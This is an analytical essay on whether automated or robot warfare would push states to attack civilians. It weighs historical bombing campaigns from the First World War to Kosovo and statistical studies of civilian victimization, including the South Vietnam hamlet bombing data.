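Commanders may respond to better accuracy by attacking more places where civilians live. Pape said in Amanpour and Company's *Many Will Die* (2026), a television interview about the Iran war, that the allure of precision leads planners to choose targets in civilian areas. IAPS, a policy institute that studies AI, warns in *AI Decision Support Systems* that software advising commanders could also mistake civilian sites for military ones and underestimate the harm a strike would do. Both objections concern incidental harm, so they are good reasons to expect wars fought with precise weapons to kill civilians, but weak evidence that states will choose civilians as targets.

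### Attacking judgement and data

Automation may also make some people more valuable to an army. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay dispute the idea that AI will simply replace soldiers. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle in a drone's video is a missile launcher. Judgement means deciding what matters, such as whether destroying the launcher is worth the risk to people living nearby. AI makes prediction easier, which raises demand for whatever is used with it, just as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. Armies that make more predictions will therefore need more good data and more people to judge what to do with those predictions.

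In their 2020 essay, they expect machines to take over logistics and administration, because data are plentiful and the goals are clear, but not strategy and command, where data are scarce and the goals are disputed. Automating targeting can be dangerous even when the goal is clear, since poor data may lead a weapon to fire on civilians or friendly troops. They expect most military work to need people and machines together, which would put Gartzke's battlefield without human targets far in the future.

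An enemy that cannot beat the machines would then have good reason to attack the judgement and data behind them. Goldfarb and Lindsay call an organisation's capacity for judgement an "increasingly attractive target". They expect enemies to attack it mostly by corrupting the data that AI systems learn from, spreading disinformation, and trying to divide alliances and societies, rather than by bombing. They also expect enemies to make their own forces morally harder for an AI-equipped army to strike. An enemy could do this by hiding among civilians, which would endanger those civilians even if nobody chose to attack them.

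Bombs could serve the same purpose. Large robot forces would also raise the value of hitting command systems. *Reimagining Military C2 in the Age of AI* (2024), from the American think tank SCSP, argues that AI will be essential to US command and control when both sides field large numbers of robots. An enemy that accepts this would want to destroy the headquarters, communication links and computers involved.

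This does not make presidents and ministers the obvious targets. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to spread judgement through an organisation, so that even junior personnel have to weigh political consequences. Killing one leader would remove only a small part of that judgement. Pape argues that cutting a capital off from its army rarely paralyses the army, because national leaders give broad instructions and commanders nearer the fighting control the battle. Remotely operated weapons are easier to cut off than the armies he studied, since their crews need a constant link to each machine. But that gives an enemy more reason to attack the crews and their radio links, as Kallenborn predicts, than to attack the cabinet.

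What an enemy attacks also depends heavily on whether humans keep making the judgements. OODA Loop, a site on technology and strategy, quotes the researchers behind the 2022 article asking which parts of judgement, if any, machines cannot take over. The more judgement armies automate, the more an enemy gains by attacking computers instead of officers. Some of those computers may be in commercial data centres that also serve hospitals and banks, so attacking them could harm civilians much as attacking a power station would.

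## Bombing campaigns from 1914 to 1999

The heavy bomber is the closest historical parallel to a machine that fights in a soldier's place, and Gartzke treats it as a precedent. He argues that Britain and the United States invested in bombers to avoid the losses of trench warfare, intending to hit military targets. In his account, they turned to killing civilians on a huge scale when destroying equipment from a distance failed to coerce the enemy. If he is right, governments with robot armies could easily do the same. But air forces had several other reasons for bombing cities, and the order in which they changed targets helps to distinguish those reasons from the one he gives.

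### From the trenches to Douhet

German airships and Gotha bombers attacked London in the First World War but did not change the course of the war. On the Western Front, the armies were stuck in trench lines, and each attempt to break through could cause hundreds of thousands of casualties. The Italian strategist Giulio Douhet wanted to use aircraft to bypass the armies in the next war. *High explosive, damp squibs* (Overy, 2017) summarises the theory he published in 1921. An air force would first destroy the enemy's air force, then drop explosives and chemical weapons on the enemy's cities. Douhet thought a modern nation was most fragile in its crowded industrial cities, so he expected society to collapse and the government to ask for peace. He considered this more humane than another war like the First World War.

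British airmen had formed similar views in 1917 and 1918, and the commanders of Britain's later bomber offensive knew very little about Douhet. The idea seems to have come more from the experience of the trenches than from one book.

Douhet and Gartzke both predict attacks on cities, but for nearly opposite reasons. Gartzke expects them when there are no soldiers at the front to kill. Douhet wanted them because fighting at the front had killed so many soldiers without deciding the war, and robot armies would weaken that motive.

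Between the world wars, Britain used aircraft against rebels in Iraq, Afghanistan and Africa who could not bomb Britain. In a book that Overy reviewed, Thomas Hippler argues that this "air policing" became the model for the large bombing campaigns of the Second World War.

### How Britain came to bomb cities

When France surrendered in June 1940, Britain lost its foothold on the continent and could no longer fight the main German army. Winston Churchill wrote that July that Britain had no continental army able to defeat Germany, and that only a devastating attack by heavy bombers would bring Hitler down. He came close to saying that Britain would bomb the German homeland because it could not reach German soldiers, though the reason was that Britain's army was too weak to beat them, not that there were no soldiers to fight.

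The Royal Air Force (RAF) attacked industrial targets before it turned to cities, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), a team of about a thousand people who studied the results of the bombing. In 1940 the RAF briefly attacked these targets in daylight, but stopped because it was losing too many aircraft. It then attacked oil, aluminium and aircraft plants at night, but stopped because crews could not find them often enough.

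The Butt Report of August 1941 showed how inaccurate British bombing was. David Butt, a civil servant, compared crews' claims with photographs from about a hundred raids. Of the aircraft whose crews claimed to have attacked their targets, about one in three had come within five miles. Over the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, the figure was about one in ten. On 14 February 1942 the Air Ministry directed Bomber Command to concentrate on the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, made clear that crews should aim at built-up areas, not dockyards or aircraft factories.

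Aircrew losses therefore led the RAF to bomb at night, and inaccuracy then led it to bomb whole cities. Gartzke also mentions inaccuracy, but he adds that destroying equipment had failed to coerce Germany, and this explanation fits the dates poorly. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the RAF dropped 16,000 tons of bombs in 1940 and 46,000 in 1941, compared with 676,000 in 1944. By February 1942 it had not destroyed enough equipment to find out whether doing so would coerce Germany.

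The RAF kept bombing cities even after it could hit smaller targets. In the second half of 1944, better navigation let it attack industrial targets again, with notable success, but it sent only part of its force against them, and the tonnage dropped on cities rose steeply that autumn. If inaccuracy had been the only reason for bombing cities, those raids should have declined. But by then the RAF had built a force and a doctrine around destroying cities.

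American commanders responded differently to similar losses. They sent bombers over Germany in daylight to hit particular industries, and on 14 October 1943 they lost 62 of the 228 that attacked the ball-bearing plants at Schweinfurt. They then suspended raids deep into Germany until long-range fighters were available to escort the bombers. Only about 20% of the bombs they aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, and many of the rest hit whatever was nearby. Both air forces killed large numbers of civilians, but British policy was to target them.

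### What the bombing did to Germany

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that air attacks on Germany killed at least 305,000 people, injured at least 780,000 and left about 7.5 million homeless. Douhet's theory came closest to success after the raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943, which destroyed about a third of the city's houses. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, told Hitler that a series of such attacks might end the war quickly. The RAF wrecked one major city after another, but no later raid caused the same shock.

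Morale did fall. The investigators concluded that Germans would have voted to leave the war well before the surrender if they had been free to. But they lived in a police state, and most kept going to work. Douhet had assumed that miserable people would force their government to end the war, but the Germans had no means of doing so and perhaps didn't want to.

German war production kept rising while Allied bombers attacked the country's cities. Germany accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, up from 15,596 in 1942. Before the autumn of 1944, production in a bombed city usually recovered within a few weeks, partly because the factories stood on the outskirts. Machine tools often survived when the buildings around them collapsed, and German managers split aircraft production among many small sites.

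Attacks on oil and transport worked much better. Synthetic oil production fell from 316,000 tons a month before the main attacks to 17,000 tons in September 1944. Allied bombers needed 6,552 sorties over a year to hold the largest plant, at Leuna, to an average of 9% of capacity, because workers repeatedly restarted it, sometimes within days. Raids on railways and canals eventually cut off the coal that powered the economy. Venable and Lukasik cite later histories by Adam Tooze and Phillips O'Brien to argue that bombing helped Allied armies greatly by depriving German forces of supplies and mobility. This mechanism is denial, and it depended little on despair among people in the cities.

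### The decision to burn Japan's cities

In Japan the Americans abandoned the restraint they had attempted in Germany. B-29 bombers based in the Mariana Islands began attacking in November 1944, mainly targeting aircraft-engine factories. They flew at about 30,000 feet, and fewer than 10% of their bombs hit the target areas. On the night of 9 March 1945 they attacked Tokyo with incendiaries from about 7,000 feet and burned 15 square miles of its most crowded districts. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the raid killed or injured about 185,000 people.

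Pape points out that air force headquarters had been interested in fire raids since at least the middle of 1944 and ordered test raids on 11 November, before the first precision strikes. This counts against the usual explanation that precision bombing had failed. In January headquarters replaced Haywood Hansell, who wanted to continue precision bombing, with Curtis LeMay, who was known to favour night fire raids. Pape thinks the main motive was to show that air power could win the war. The navy could count the ships it had sunk, but the effect of a damaged factory was hard to measure, and a photograph of a burned city was much easier to show to the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

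Rivalry between armed services is therefore another possible cause of attacks on civilians, and it could easily persist after warfare is automated. A drone force competing with an army for funding would have reason to choose targets that look impressive on film.

Low losses also made the new method attractive. In the ten days from 9 March, the B-29s flew 1,595 sorties against four cities and lost 22 aircraft, or about 1.4%. Losses on earlier missions had averaged 3.6%. Fear of ground casualties mattered more to the wider strategy. American leaders were planning to invade Japan in November 1945 and hoped that bombing and blockade would weaken its resistance or make the invasion unnecessary. Japan still had two million soldiers on the home islands, and American leaders wanted to avoid fighting them.

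### The dispute over Japan's surrender

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's 1946 summary estimates that nine months of air attack killed about 330,000 Japanese civilians, including about 100,000 at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its total of 806,000 dead and injured is far below the 2.2 million that Pape takes from another volume of the same survey.

Gartzke argues that destroying Japan's equipment was not enough to make it surrender. Japan's leaders kept preparing to defend the home islands while their military and industrial power collapsed, and in his view only the deliberate killing of civilians with two atomic bombs made them abandon those plans.

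Pape disagrees. By August, American bombers had already burned so many cities that atomic weapons could not have added greatly to the destruction. The public was not pressing the government to surrender, and the army remained disciplined. Pape argues that Japan's leaders gave in because they no longer believed they could hold the home islands. The naval blockade had cut off supplies from abroad, and the fall of Okinawa had brought southern Japan within range of American tactical aircraft. The Soviet Union then attacked on 9 August and quickly broke the Japanese armies in Manchuria, which suggested that the home army would also do worse than its commanders expected. On this account, Japan surrendered because of denial, and would probably have done so at about the same time without any bombing of its cities.

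Investigators from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey gave more credit to air power in general. They believed Japan would certainly have surrendered by the end of 1945, and probably by 1 November, even without the atomic bombs, the Soviet attack or a planned invasion. They also estimated that the blockade alone would have cut war production to 40–50% below its peak by August. Their conclusion about surrender relies partly on what Japanese leaders said after the defeat, when many had reason to claim they had favoured peace.

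Their account of the final meetings is a problem for both Gartzke's and Pape's arguments. Japan's inner war council had been discussing how to end the war since May, so the leadership was not united behind fighting on when the atomic bombs fell. After Hiroshima and the Soviet attack, the council was still split three to three over whether to insist on conditions, and neither shock had changed the minds of the army minister and the two chiefs of staff. The prime minister then used the fear of more atomic attacks to bring in the emperor, who chose to surrender. This suggests that the bombs mattered at the end, mostly by giving people who already wanted peace a way to overrule the others.

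Hiroshima, the Soviet attack and Nagasaki came within four days of one another, so the timing cannot show which of them led Japan to surrender. Even if Gartzke is right about the atomic bombs, the case gives limited support to his prediction about robot wars. Conventional bombs had already killed more than twice as many Japanese civilians as the atomic bombs did, without forcing a surrender. If only nuclear weapons could force one, a state that attacked cities with conventional drones should expect to fail.

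### Johnson and Nixon over North Vietnam

American bombing of North Vietnam allows a closer comparison because the same attacker bombed the same country twice, with different results. President Johnson's campaign, Rolling Thunder, ran from March 1965 to October 1968 and aimed to make North Vietnam negotiate and stop sending men and supplies to the war in the South. Johnson's civilian advisers wanted to threaten the North's small industrial sector by destroying it gradually. Military commanders pressed for heavier attacks. The campaign also targeted supply routes and, later, most of the remaining industry.

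None of this worked. According to Pape, the guerrillas in the South needed only 15 to 34 tons of supplies a day from the North, which a small convoy of lorries could carry. The bombing killed about 52,000 civilians, or 0.3% of the North's population, and the North's leaders were prepared to lose far more people to unite Vietnam.

By 1972 North Vietnam had changed how it fought. It invaded the South that spring with 120,000 troops and hundreds of tanks and artillery pieces, which used several thousand tons of fuel and ammunition a day. President Nixon first tried gradually increasing the threat, but this failed. From May, the Linebacker I campaign mined the North's ports and attacked bridges, railways and fuel stores. Imports fell by about 80%. The offensive stalled, and in October the North accepted terms it had refused in May. The deal broke down because South Vietnam would not sign, and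 the eleven-day Linebacker II campaign in December brought the North back to negotiations.

The more successful bombing killed fewer civilians. Pape cites an estimate that air raids killed 13,000 people in the North in 1972, and North Vietnam itself counted 1,623 deaths in Hanoi and Haiphong during Linebacker II. He therefore rejects the popular belief that terror in Hanoi produced the agreement.

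One objection is that Nixon got a deal because he asked for less than Johnson had. The agreement left North Vietnamese troops in the South, and the North conquered it in 1975. Pape replies that the North rejected a ceasefire in May 1972, when it was winning and would have kept more territory, but accepted one after its offensive had failed. His reply is persuasive about the timing, but it also shows how little the bombing achieved. South Vietnamese soldiers also had to hold their positions while American aircraft cut off the attackers' supplies.

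The table gives Pape's verdicts on seven campaigns. It leaves out threats of gradually increasing harm, which he rates separately. These include the American nuclear threats that he credits with ending the Korean War.

| Campaign | Punishing civilians | Attacking forces and their supplies, with a ground threat |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1942–45 | Failed | Failed |
| Japan, 1944–45 | Failed | Succeeded |
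| Korea, 1950–51 | Failed | Succeeded |
| Korea, 1952–53 | Failed | Failed |
| North Vietnam, 1965–68 | Failed | Failed |
| North Vietnam, 1972 | Not tried | Succeeded |
| Iraq, 1991 | Not tried | Succeeded |

Seven cases are too few to prove a general rule, and some of the verdicts depend on how success is defined. Venable and Lukasik object that Pape counts Germany as a failure because Allied armies had to fight all the way to Berlin, even though bombing made that fight much easier. Larger statistical comparisons of bombing campaigns can test whether his pattern holds more widely.

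Rolling Thunder also fits poorly with the prediction that failure leads to attacks on people. The campaign failed for more than three years, and by one count American pilots eventually hit all but 14 of the 242 targets on the Joint Chiefs' list. Yet Johnson did not order them to bomb the population or systematically breach the dikes that protected the rice fields. In 1972 Nixon also worried about criticism at home if many civilians died. Both presidents instead accepted terms short of victory.

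### Iraq and Kosovo

In 1991 a coalition led by the United States bombed Iraq for 38 days before sending in ground troops to drive its army out of Kuwait. About 150 Americans died in battle in the whole war. Planners targeted power stations, bridges, telephone exchanges and government buildings from the start, and they aimed some strikes at Saddam Hussein. The attacks on electricity shut down water pumps and sewage plants as well as radars. Venable and Lukasik write that these attacks were mainly meant to disrupt air defences and communications, but that some planners also welcomed the effect on civilians.

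As the war went on, however, most of the bombing shifted to the Iraqi army in and around Kuwait. After American aircraft hit a shelter in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad on 13 February and killed more than 400 civilians, commanders sharply restricted attacks on the capital.

Gartzke and Pape disagree about this war too. Gartzke uses Saddam as an example of a leader who refused to give in. Pape argues that bombing coerced Iraq into leaving Kuwait by wrecking its ability to resist a ground attack, and that the strikes on leaders and communications failed. On 22 February, two days before the ground offensive, Iraq accepted a Soviet plan for withdrawal, but the United States rejected the terms. Saddam had therefore conceded more under bombing than Gartzke allows, although he also faced a large army across the border.

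NATO had no such army ready when it began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop Serbian forces from driving Albanians out of Kosovo. The Serbian units spread out and hid. NATO aircraft mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, which made small groups of vehicles harder to find and identify. The expulsions accelerated during the bombing.

NATO then widened its targets. In April its aircraft hit the interior ministry in Belgrade, bridges over the Danube at Novi Sad and the headquarters of Serbian state television, where 16 people died. In May they cut power to much of Serbia. President Slobodan Milošević accepted NATO's terms in early June, after about ten weeks of bombing. NATO had no combat deaths, and Human Rights Watch later counted about 500 civilians killed by its bombs.

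Venable and Lukasik argue that Milošević began to give way only after NATO turned to targets deep inside Serbia. Serbs believed that NATO was deliberately hitting civilian targets, and this convinced him that the alliance was willing to destroy the country's infrastructure. If so, punishment, or the threat of more, worked better here than Pape's theory suggests. But Russia was also pressing Milošević to settle, and NATO governments had begun to discuss a ground invasion openly.

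The contrast between Iraq and Kosovo is some of the best support for the claim so far. In Iraq, the coalition concentrated on the enemy army, which sat in open desert. In Kosovo, the army was hard to find, and NATO moved on to bridges, the power supply and government buildings. Attackers who cannot find an army face much the same problem as attackers fighting an army with no people in it. But most of NATO's new targets were dual-use, and NATO did not set out to kill the people living near them.

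Both weaker sides also used force against civilians, as the claim predicts for one-sided wars. Iraq fired about 40 ballistic missiles at Israel, which was not fighting, in the hope of drawing it in and splitting the coalition's Arab members from the rest. This fits Gartzke's expectation that a weaker side will target its enemy's allies and their populations. Serbian forces attacked the civilians they could reach, the Kosovo Albanians. But Serbian forces had been expelling Kosovo Albanians before the bombing and wanted the land, so annexation explains these attacks better.

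### How robots differ from bombers

The main limit of the analogy between bombing and automated warfare is that bombers carried people. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Britain and the United States lost nearly 160,000 airmen in the air war against Germany. To protect crews, the RAF turned to night attacks in 1940 and NATO kept its pilots at high altitude over Kosovo in 1999. Both decisions made military targets harder to hit. A commander with uncrewed aircraft could send them low and in daylight, and accept losses that would have stopped the RAF. Automation would then remove one of the pressures that shifted bombing from armies to cities.

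Automation would also remove one of the defender's weaknesses. German factories built more fighters than ever in 1944, but American escorts were shooting down experienced pilots faster than Germany could replace them. By that spring the German air force was no longer an effective opponent. A robot air force would have no pilots to lose, so an attacker would have to destroy the aircraft or cut off their supplies. A lack of fuel might still have grounded it, since the oil shortage hurt both German training and operations.

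The defenders in these campaigns also still had armies in the field, and Pape's four successes all depended partly on ground forces that could attack or hold territory. Bombers alone could not occupy territory, so a state that could have sent ground robots into Kosovo in 1999 would have had less need to cut off Belgrade's electricity.

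## Statistical studies of attacks on civilians

Political scientists have also compared large numbers of wars to learn when states choose to attack civilians and whether doing so gets them what they want. A government may keep attacking civilians even if it rarely works. The claim about automation is mainly about what governments choose to do, so evidence that bombing cities fails would weaken it only if governments noticed the failures and acted on them.

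### When states choose to target civilians

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, Downes (2006) analysed wars between states from 1816 to 2003. He recorded whether each combatant had victimized civilians and whether it was fighting a war of attrition, in which each side tries to wear down the other's forces. He left out combatants that he thought could not kill enemy civilians. He found that states were more likely to target civilians in wars of attrition and in wars to annex territory.

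Downes attributes the link between wars of attrition and attacks on civilians to desperation. Attacking civilians lets a government in a long war with heavy losses keep fighting with fewer casualties among its own troops, and might make the enemy quit. His main example is the British blockade of Germany in the First World War, which aimed to starve the population while the armies were deadlocked in France. In wars of annexation, he argues, the invader attacks civilians because it fears they could threaten its troops during the war and rebel later.

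In *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008), Downes adds that democracies have been especially likely to target civilians when they were desperate. He argues that in wars where they held back, including the American-led wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003, quick victories over much weaker enemies allowed them to win without giving up their principles. If he is right, a state whose robots can beat a weak opponent in a few weeks has little reason to attack that opponent's cities, and civilians would be in more danger in long wars between well-matched robot armies.

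Other researchers tested similar ideas on all interstate wars from 1900 to 2003, using different measures. They estimated how many civilians each side killed on purpose and what share of the war it spent on each military strategy. The Boers, for example, scored 70% for guerrilla warfare because they fought the British conventionally for the first nine months and then as guerrillas until the war ended in 1902. The researchers also found more deliberate killing in wars of attrition and wars with expansive aims, as well as in long wars and campaigns against guerrillas. But they found no evidence that democracies behave differently from other states. States that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions did not kill fewer civilians on purpose, even when both sides had signed.

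Both measures have weaknesses. A yes-or-no record treats a state that killed thousands of civilians like one that killed millions, while a count depends on death tolls that are often guesses. The Wilson Quarterly's *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's book, points out that historians know the military deaths of the First World War to the nearest million but cannot estimate civilian deaths even that closely. The findings on attrition and annexation are fairly secure because the two analyses agree on them despite measuring different things, but the role of democracy is still unresolved.

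Neither analysis provides much evidence about wars between very unequal opponents outside the system of states. MacDonald, in *Civilized Barbarism*, collected 193 cases of colonial war from 1816 to 2003. In those wars, three-quarters of the states targeted civilians, compared with less than a third in the comparison group. Colonial armies usually had far better weapons than their opponents, as the side with robots would in a one-sided automated war. Gartzke expects the weaker side in such a war to attack civilians, but the colonial record suggests that the stronger side may do so too. But superior weapons were not the only cause. MacDonald attributes the brutality to the particular strategic aims, norms and institutions of colonial powers, and many of these powers also wanted the land.

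### What machines do to desperation

In past wars of attrition, governments' wish to save soldiers and their fear of defeat usually grew together, because soldiers kept dying as the war dragged on. Automation would weaken the wish to save soldiers but not necessarily the fear of defeat. If two robot armies fight for years without a result, their governments may become just as anxious to end the war, and may see cities as the only targets they have not tried.

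In these data sets, no war combined long fighting with light casualties, so they can't show which motive matters more. In the study of wars since 1900, duration and strategy were only moderately correlated, at 0.37, and long wars had more deliberate killing of civilians even after the researchers controlled for strategy. This hints that a long stalemate might be dangerous in itself. However, long wars also kill more soldiers, and civilian deaths tend to accumulate the longer a war lasts.

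A deadlocked front may even protect some civilians. In *The Logic of Vulnerability and Civilian Victimization*, Costalli, Moro and Ruggeri studied Italy from 1943 to 1945, where the side that held the territory was fighting both an invading army and partisans. They argue that this side was most dangerous to civilians when the front line was moving, because its supplies became unreliable and it knew less about who was helping the enemy. Troops among the population carried out those attacks, so a static front held by machines might reduce such attacks while leaving distant cities exposed to missiles.

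The researchers who studied wars since 1900 also think states kill civilians partly to reduce the enemy's war production. Automation could strengthen this motive, because the people who build and program a robot army's machines would become more valuable targets, at least until machines ran the factories too.

### Whether it works between states

Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, looked for every attempt to coerce a country with air power between 1917 and 1999. Of the 53 attempts they found, 19 (36%) succeeded. This rate covers all coercion from the air, including attacks on armies, so it does not show how often bombing civilians works.

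Horowitz and Reiter found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable, but that greater civilian vulnerability made no difference. This supports Pape's argument for denial with many more cases than the seven campaigns described earlier. Coercion was also less likely to work when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, and it worked no better against democracies than against dictatorships. The result for democracies is some evidence against the idea that a weaker side could beat a democracy armed with robots by hurting its voters, although weaker sides have seldom had air forces to try this with.

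If the 53 attempts were a random sample, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 24% and 49%. With so few cases, a modest effect of hurting civilians could also have gone unnoticed.

In a 2010 chapter on interstate wars, Alexander Downes and Kathryn McNabb Cochran reached a conclusion less discouraging for attackers: states that victimized civilians were more likely to win, according to a review of *Rethinking Violence*, the book that contains the chapter. However, all but one of these victories were already more than 80 years old; the exception was Beirut in 1982. Expelling a population to secure its land is conquest rather than coercion, so victories won that way are not evidence of whether bombing cities would end a war fought by robots.

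Arreguin-Toft's *The [F]utility of Barbarism* (2003) used a standard data set of interstate and colonial wars and concluded that systematically harming noncombatants makes military operations costlier and riskier and spoils the chances of a peaceful occupation afterwards. The two findings are compatible, because a state can win more often even if its operations are costlier and riskier.

All such comparisons face the problem that governments don't attack civilians at random. In a hypothetical set of 100 wars, a state has an 80% chance of winning each of the first 50 and a 20% chance of winning each of the rest. Attacking civilians has no effect on the outcome, but states do it in 40 of the wars with poor odds and only 10 of those with good odds. The states that attack civilians then win 16 of their 50 wars, or 32%, while those that don't win 34 of theirs, or 68%. Attacking civilians appears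 to make defeat more likely only because states did it more often in wars they were already likely to lose.

The bias can also run the other way. Strong states are better able to reach an enemy's civilians and would often have won without attacking them. Studies of bombing also tend to miss governments that gave in before any bombs fell. Statistical controls help only if researchers can measure how each war was going at the time, which is hard for nineteenth-century wars.

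### Bombed villages in South Vietnam

Researchers can deal with this problem better by comparing places within one war. In South Vietnam, American advisers regularly filled in questionnaires about security in each hamlet, and pilots recorded where they had bombed. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, combined these records for more than 10,000 hamlets between July and December 1969. They wanted to know whether bombing near a hamlet helped the government or the communist Viet Cong guerrillas control it.

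American aircraft bombed hamlets under full Viet Cong control about ten times as often as those under full government control. Viet Cong control was therefore a reason for the bombing, but a simple comparison of bombed and unbombed hamlets would make it look like a result. For this reason, the table compares hamlets that had the same level of control in July. It shows the share that had moved towards each side by December, separately for hamlets with and without bombing within two kilometres in September.

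| Control in July | Towards government, not bombed | Towards government, bombed | Towards Viet Cong, not bombed | Towards Viet Cong, bombed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full government | – | – | 31% | 60% |
| Moderate government | 12% | 1% | 25% | 36% |
| Contested | 29% | 23% | 17% | 21% |
| Moderate Viet Cong | 50% | 39% | 3% | 4% |
| Full Viet Cong | 49% | 26% | – | – |

In every row of the table, the Viet Cong did better in hamlets that were bombed than in those that were not. The 60% figure for bombed hamlets under full government control means little, however, because there were only ten of them. The difference is clearest in hamlets that the Viet Cong fully controlled, where the government gained ground in about half of those that were not bombed and about a quarter of those that were.

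Pilots might still have bombed places where the Viet Cong were about to gain strength anyway. Kocher and colleagues therefore used each hamlet's control in July and August to predict how much bombing it received in September, then tested whether the predicted bombing was linked to control in December, holding control in September constant. Separately, they matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. They found with both methods that bombing helped the Viet Cong.

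The method assumes that, once control in September is held constant, past control of a hamlet affects its future only through bombing. Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, think this is unlikely. They instead use the way an American computer graded hamlets, which is closer to an experiment.

The computer turned answers to 169 questions into scores between 1 and 5, rounded them, and combined them into a security grade from A to E. A score of 4.4999 became a 4 and a score of 4.5001 became a 5, although hamlets with those scores were practically identical. Planners who allocated air strikes saw only the final grade. Dell and Querubin reconstructed the unrounded scores and compared hamlets on either side of the cut-offs. Over the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire near populated areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets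 just below a cut-off, against an average of 28%. Ground troops did not treat the two groups differently. The gap in bombing did not appear in a 1969 trial in which the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to planners.

Compared with no bombing, the average amount of bombing increased the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points and the chance of a Viet Cong attack by 9 points. It reduced the chance that the local government collected taxes by 25 points. Few people moved away, although some American strategists had hoped bombing would drive peasants into cities, where the government could control them. These estimates apply to hamlets that aircraft bombed because of a slightly worse grade. They don't show what happened when planners had good intelligence about an important target.

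Kocher and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing selective from indiscriminate violence. If a government punishes only people it individually suspects, villagers can protect themselves by not helping the rebels. If it bombs everyone in an area, staying neutral does not protect them, and joining the rebels may even be safer. American leaflets told villagers to keep the Viet Cong out, but unarmed villagers could hardly force out armed guerrillas.

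Jason Lyall found the opposite in Chechnya, where villages that Russian artillery had shelled saw fewer rebel attacks afterwards. The soldiers, often drunk, fired at random intervals, which made the shelled villages comparable with the others. Kocher and colleagues suggest that Chechen rebels were more local, so their neighbours could put pressure on them, whereas the Viet Cong could call on a national organisation. They also argue that the number of attacks is a poor measure of rebel strength, since rebels who fully control a village have no need to attack it. Their explanation is plausible, but the two wars still show that bombing civilians does not always backfire.

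The evidence from Vietnam applies best to wars in which only one side has automated. American leaders relied on air power partly because sending ground troops was unpopular, and a government with robots might rely on them for the same reason. The enemy hid among civilians, as Gartzke expects a weaker side to do. Under those conditions, heavy bombing strengthened the enemy. Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between an area under the US Army, which relied on firepower, and one under the Marines, who placed small units in villages. The Viet Cong were less active on the Marines' side. Other differences between the two services may have contributed, but soldiers who live in a village can learn things about it that can't be observed from aircraft, and an army that replaces those soldiers with machines may lose that knowledge.

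In a stand-off war between states, people in a bombed city have no nearby guerrilla squad to join. They can work harder, leave or press their government to settle, and the Vietnamese records provide little evidence of which they would choose.

### Newer weapons than the data

Most of these studies cover periods ending by 2003 and draw heavily on wars fought with inaccurate bombs. In Vietnam, half the bombs dropped by the F-105, a common American aircraft, landed more than 447 feet from the target. Better sensors could change how effective violence against civilians is, as well as how many bystanders are killed.

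Using data from 71 countries, Zhukov (2023) finds that more repressive violence provokes more resistance up to a threshold, above which resistance declines. Inkstick's *A Desert Called Peace Part II*, an article on Zhukov's research, explains that inaccurate force works only when it is so overwhelming that it punishes the innocent along with the guilty. Governments that know more about the population can repress it with less violence. The United States dropped about 500 pounds of explosives for every resident of South Vietnam, which makes it hard to believe that the bombing failed only because it fell slightly short of the threshold.

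Selective violence may also be easier to sustain. Zhukov (2026) used declassified secret police records to study the Soviet campaign against Ukrainian insurgents between 1944 and 1950. The Soviets were more committed than the insurgents to continuing one-sided violence, and their commitment rose as their targeting became more selective. If cheap ground robots and cameras let an occupier single out individuals, this pattern suggests the occupier might use more violence against civilians. The pattern is less relevant to bombing a distant capital, where the attacker wants to influence a government and cannot reward individual residents for obeying.

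*A New Autocratic Way of War?* (2025) extends the argument to air strikes between and within states. It argues that autocracies deliberately use precision weapons to attack civilians and civilian infrastructure because controlled media and weak political participation shield their leaders from the consequences. The Loop's *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point* applies this to the more than 25,000 air raids that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates launched on Yemen between 2015 and 2022. If the argument is right, better accuracy will reduce attacks on civilians mainly where voters, courts or journalists can punish a government for the deaths, whereas the inaccuracy explanation predicts a reliable reduction. One war is weak support for a general rule about autocracies, and the older finding that regime type makes no difference is another reason for caution.

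### Why governments use a strategy that usually fails

A strategy with poor odds can still be a government's best option. Suppose a government values victory at 100 and has a 10% chance of winning. Bombing the enemy's cities would raise that chance to 15%, a gain worth 5 on average. If the government would lose aircraft and crews it values at 8, the bombing isn't worthwhile. If uncrewed aircraft reduce those losses to 2, it becomes worthwhile, even though the government still has an 85% chance of losing the war. Automation can therefore encourage attacks on civilians by reducing the attacker's losses, even if the attacks are no more effective.

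If the enemy retaliated with strikes that did damage worth 10, the same government would again do better to hold back. But the leader who decides may not bear that damage personally. A leader who expects to be removed from office, or worse, after any defeat has little to lose by gambling on a small chance of victory.

Governments may also attack civilians for reasons that have little to do with coercing the enemy. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, told President Johnson that bombing would be worth it even if it failed, because it would blunt the charge that the administration had not done everything it could. In an analysis of 103 pairs of opponents between 1989 and 2010, military control of the government had a larger effect on civilian victimization than any other factor. In a version of the later study that covers 50 countries, Zhukov (2026) examines why one side often keeps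 escalating against civilians while its rival holds back. The side that keeps escalating may expect civilians to submit, or it may not care if they resist.

Governments do not necessarily abandon a tactic when it fails. When heavy firepower had not ended the war in Vietnam, American commanders argued that they needed more of it. The computer-generated security grades that Dell and Querubin studied made this worse, because bombing a hamlet reduced its security, which lowered its next grade and made planners more likely to bomb it again.

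## Studies of killing leaders

If neither destroying machines nor bombing cities makes a government give in, an attacker can try to kill the people who decide whether it keeps fighting. States and rebels tried to kill leaders long before they had robots, so there are many cases for judging whether it works. They can also help show whether attackers target leaders because there are no soldiers to fight.

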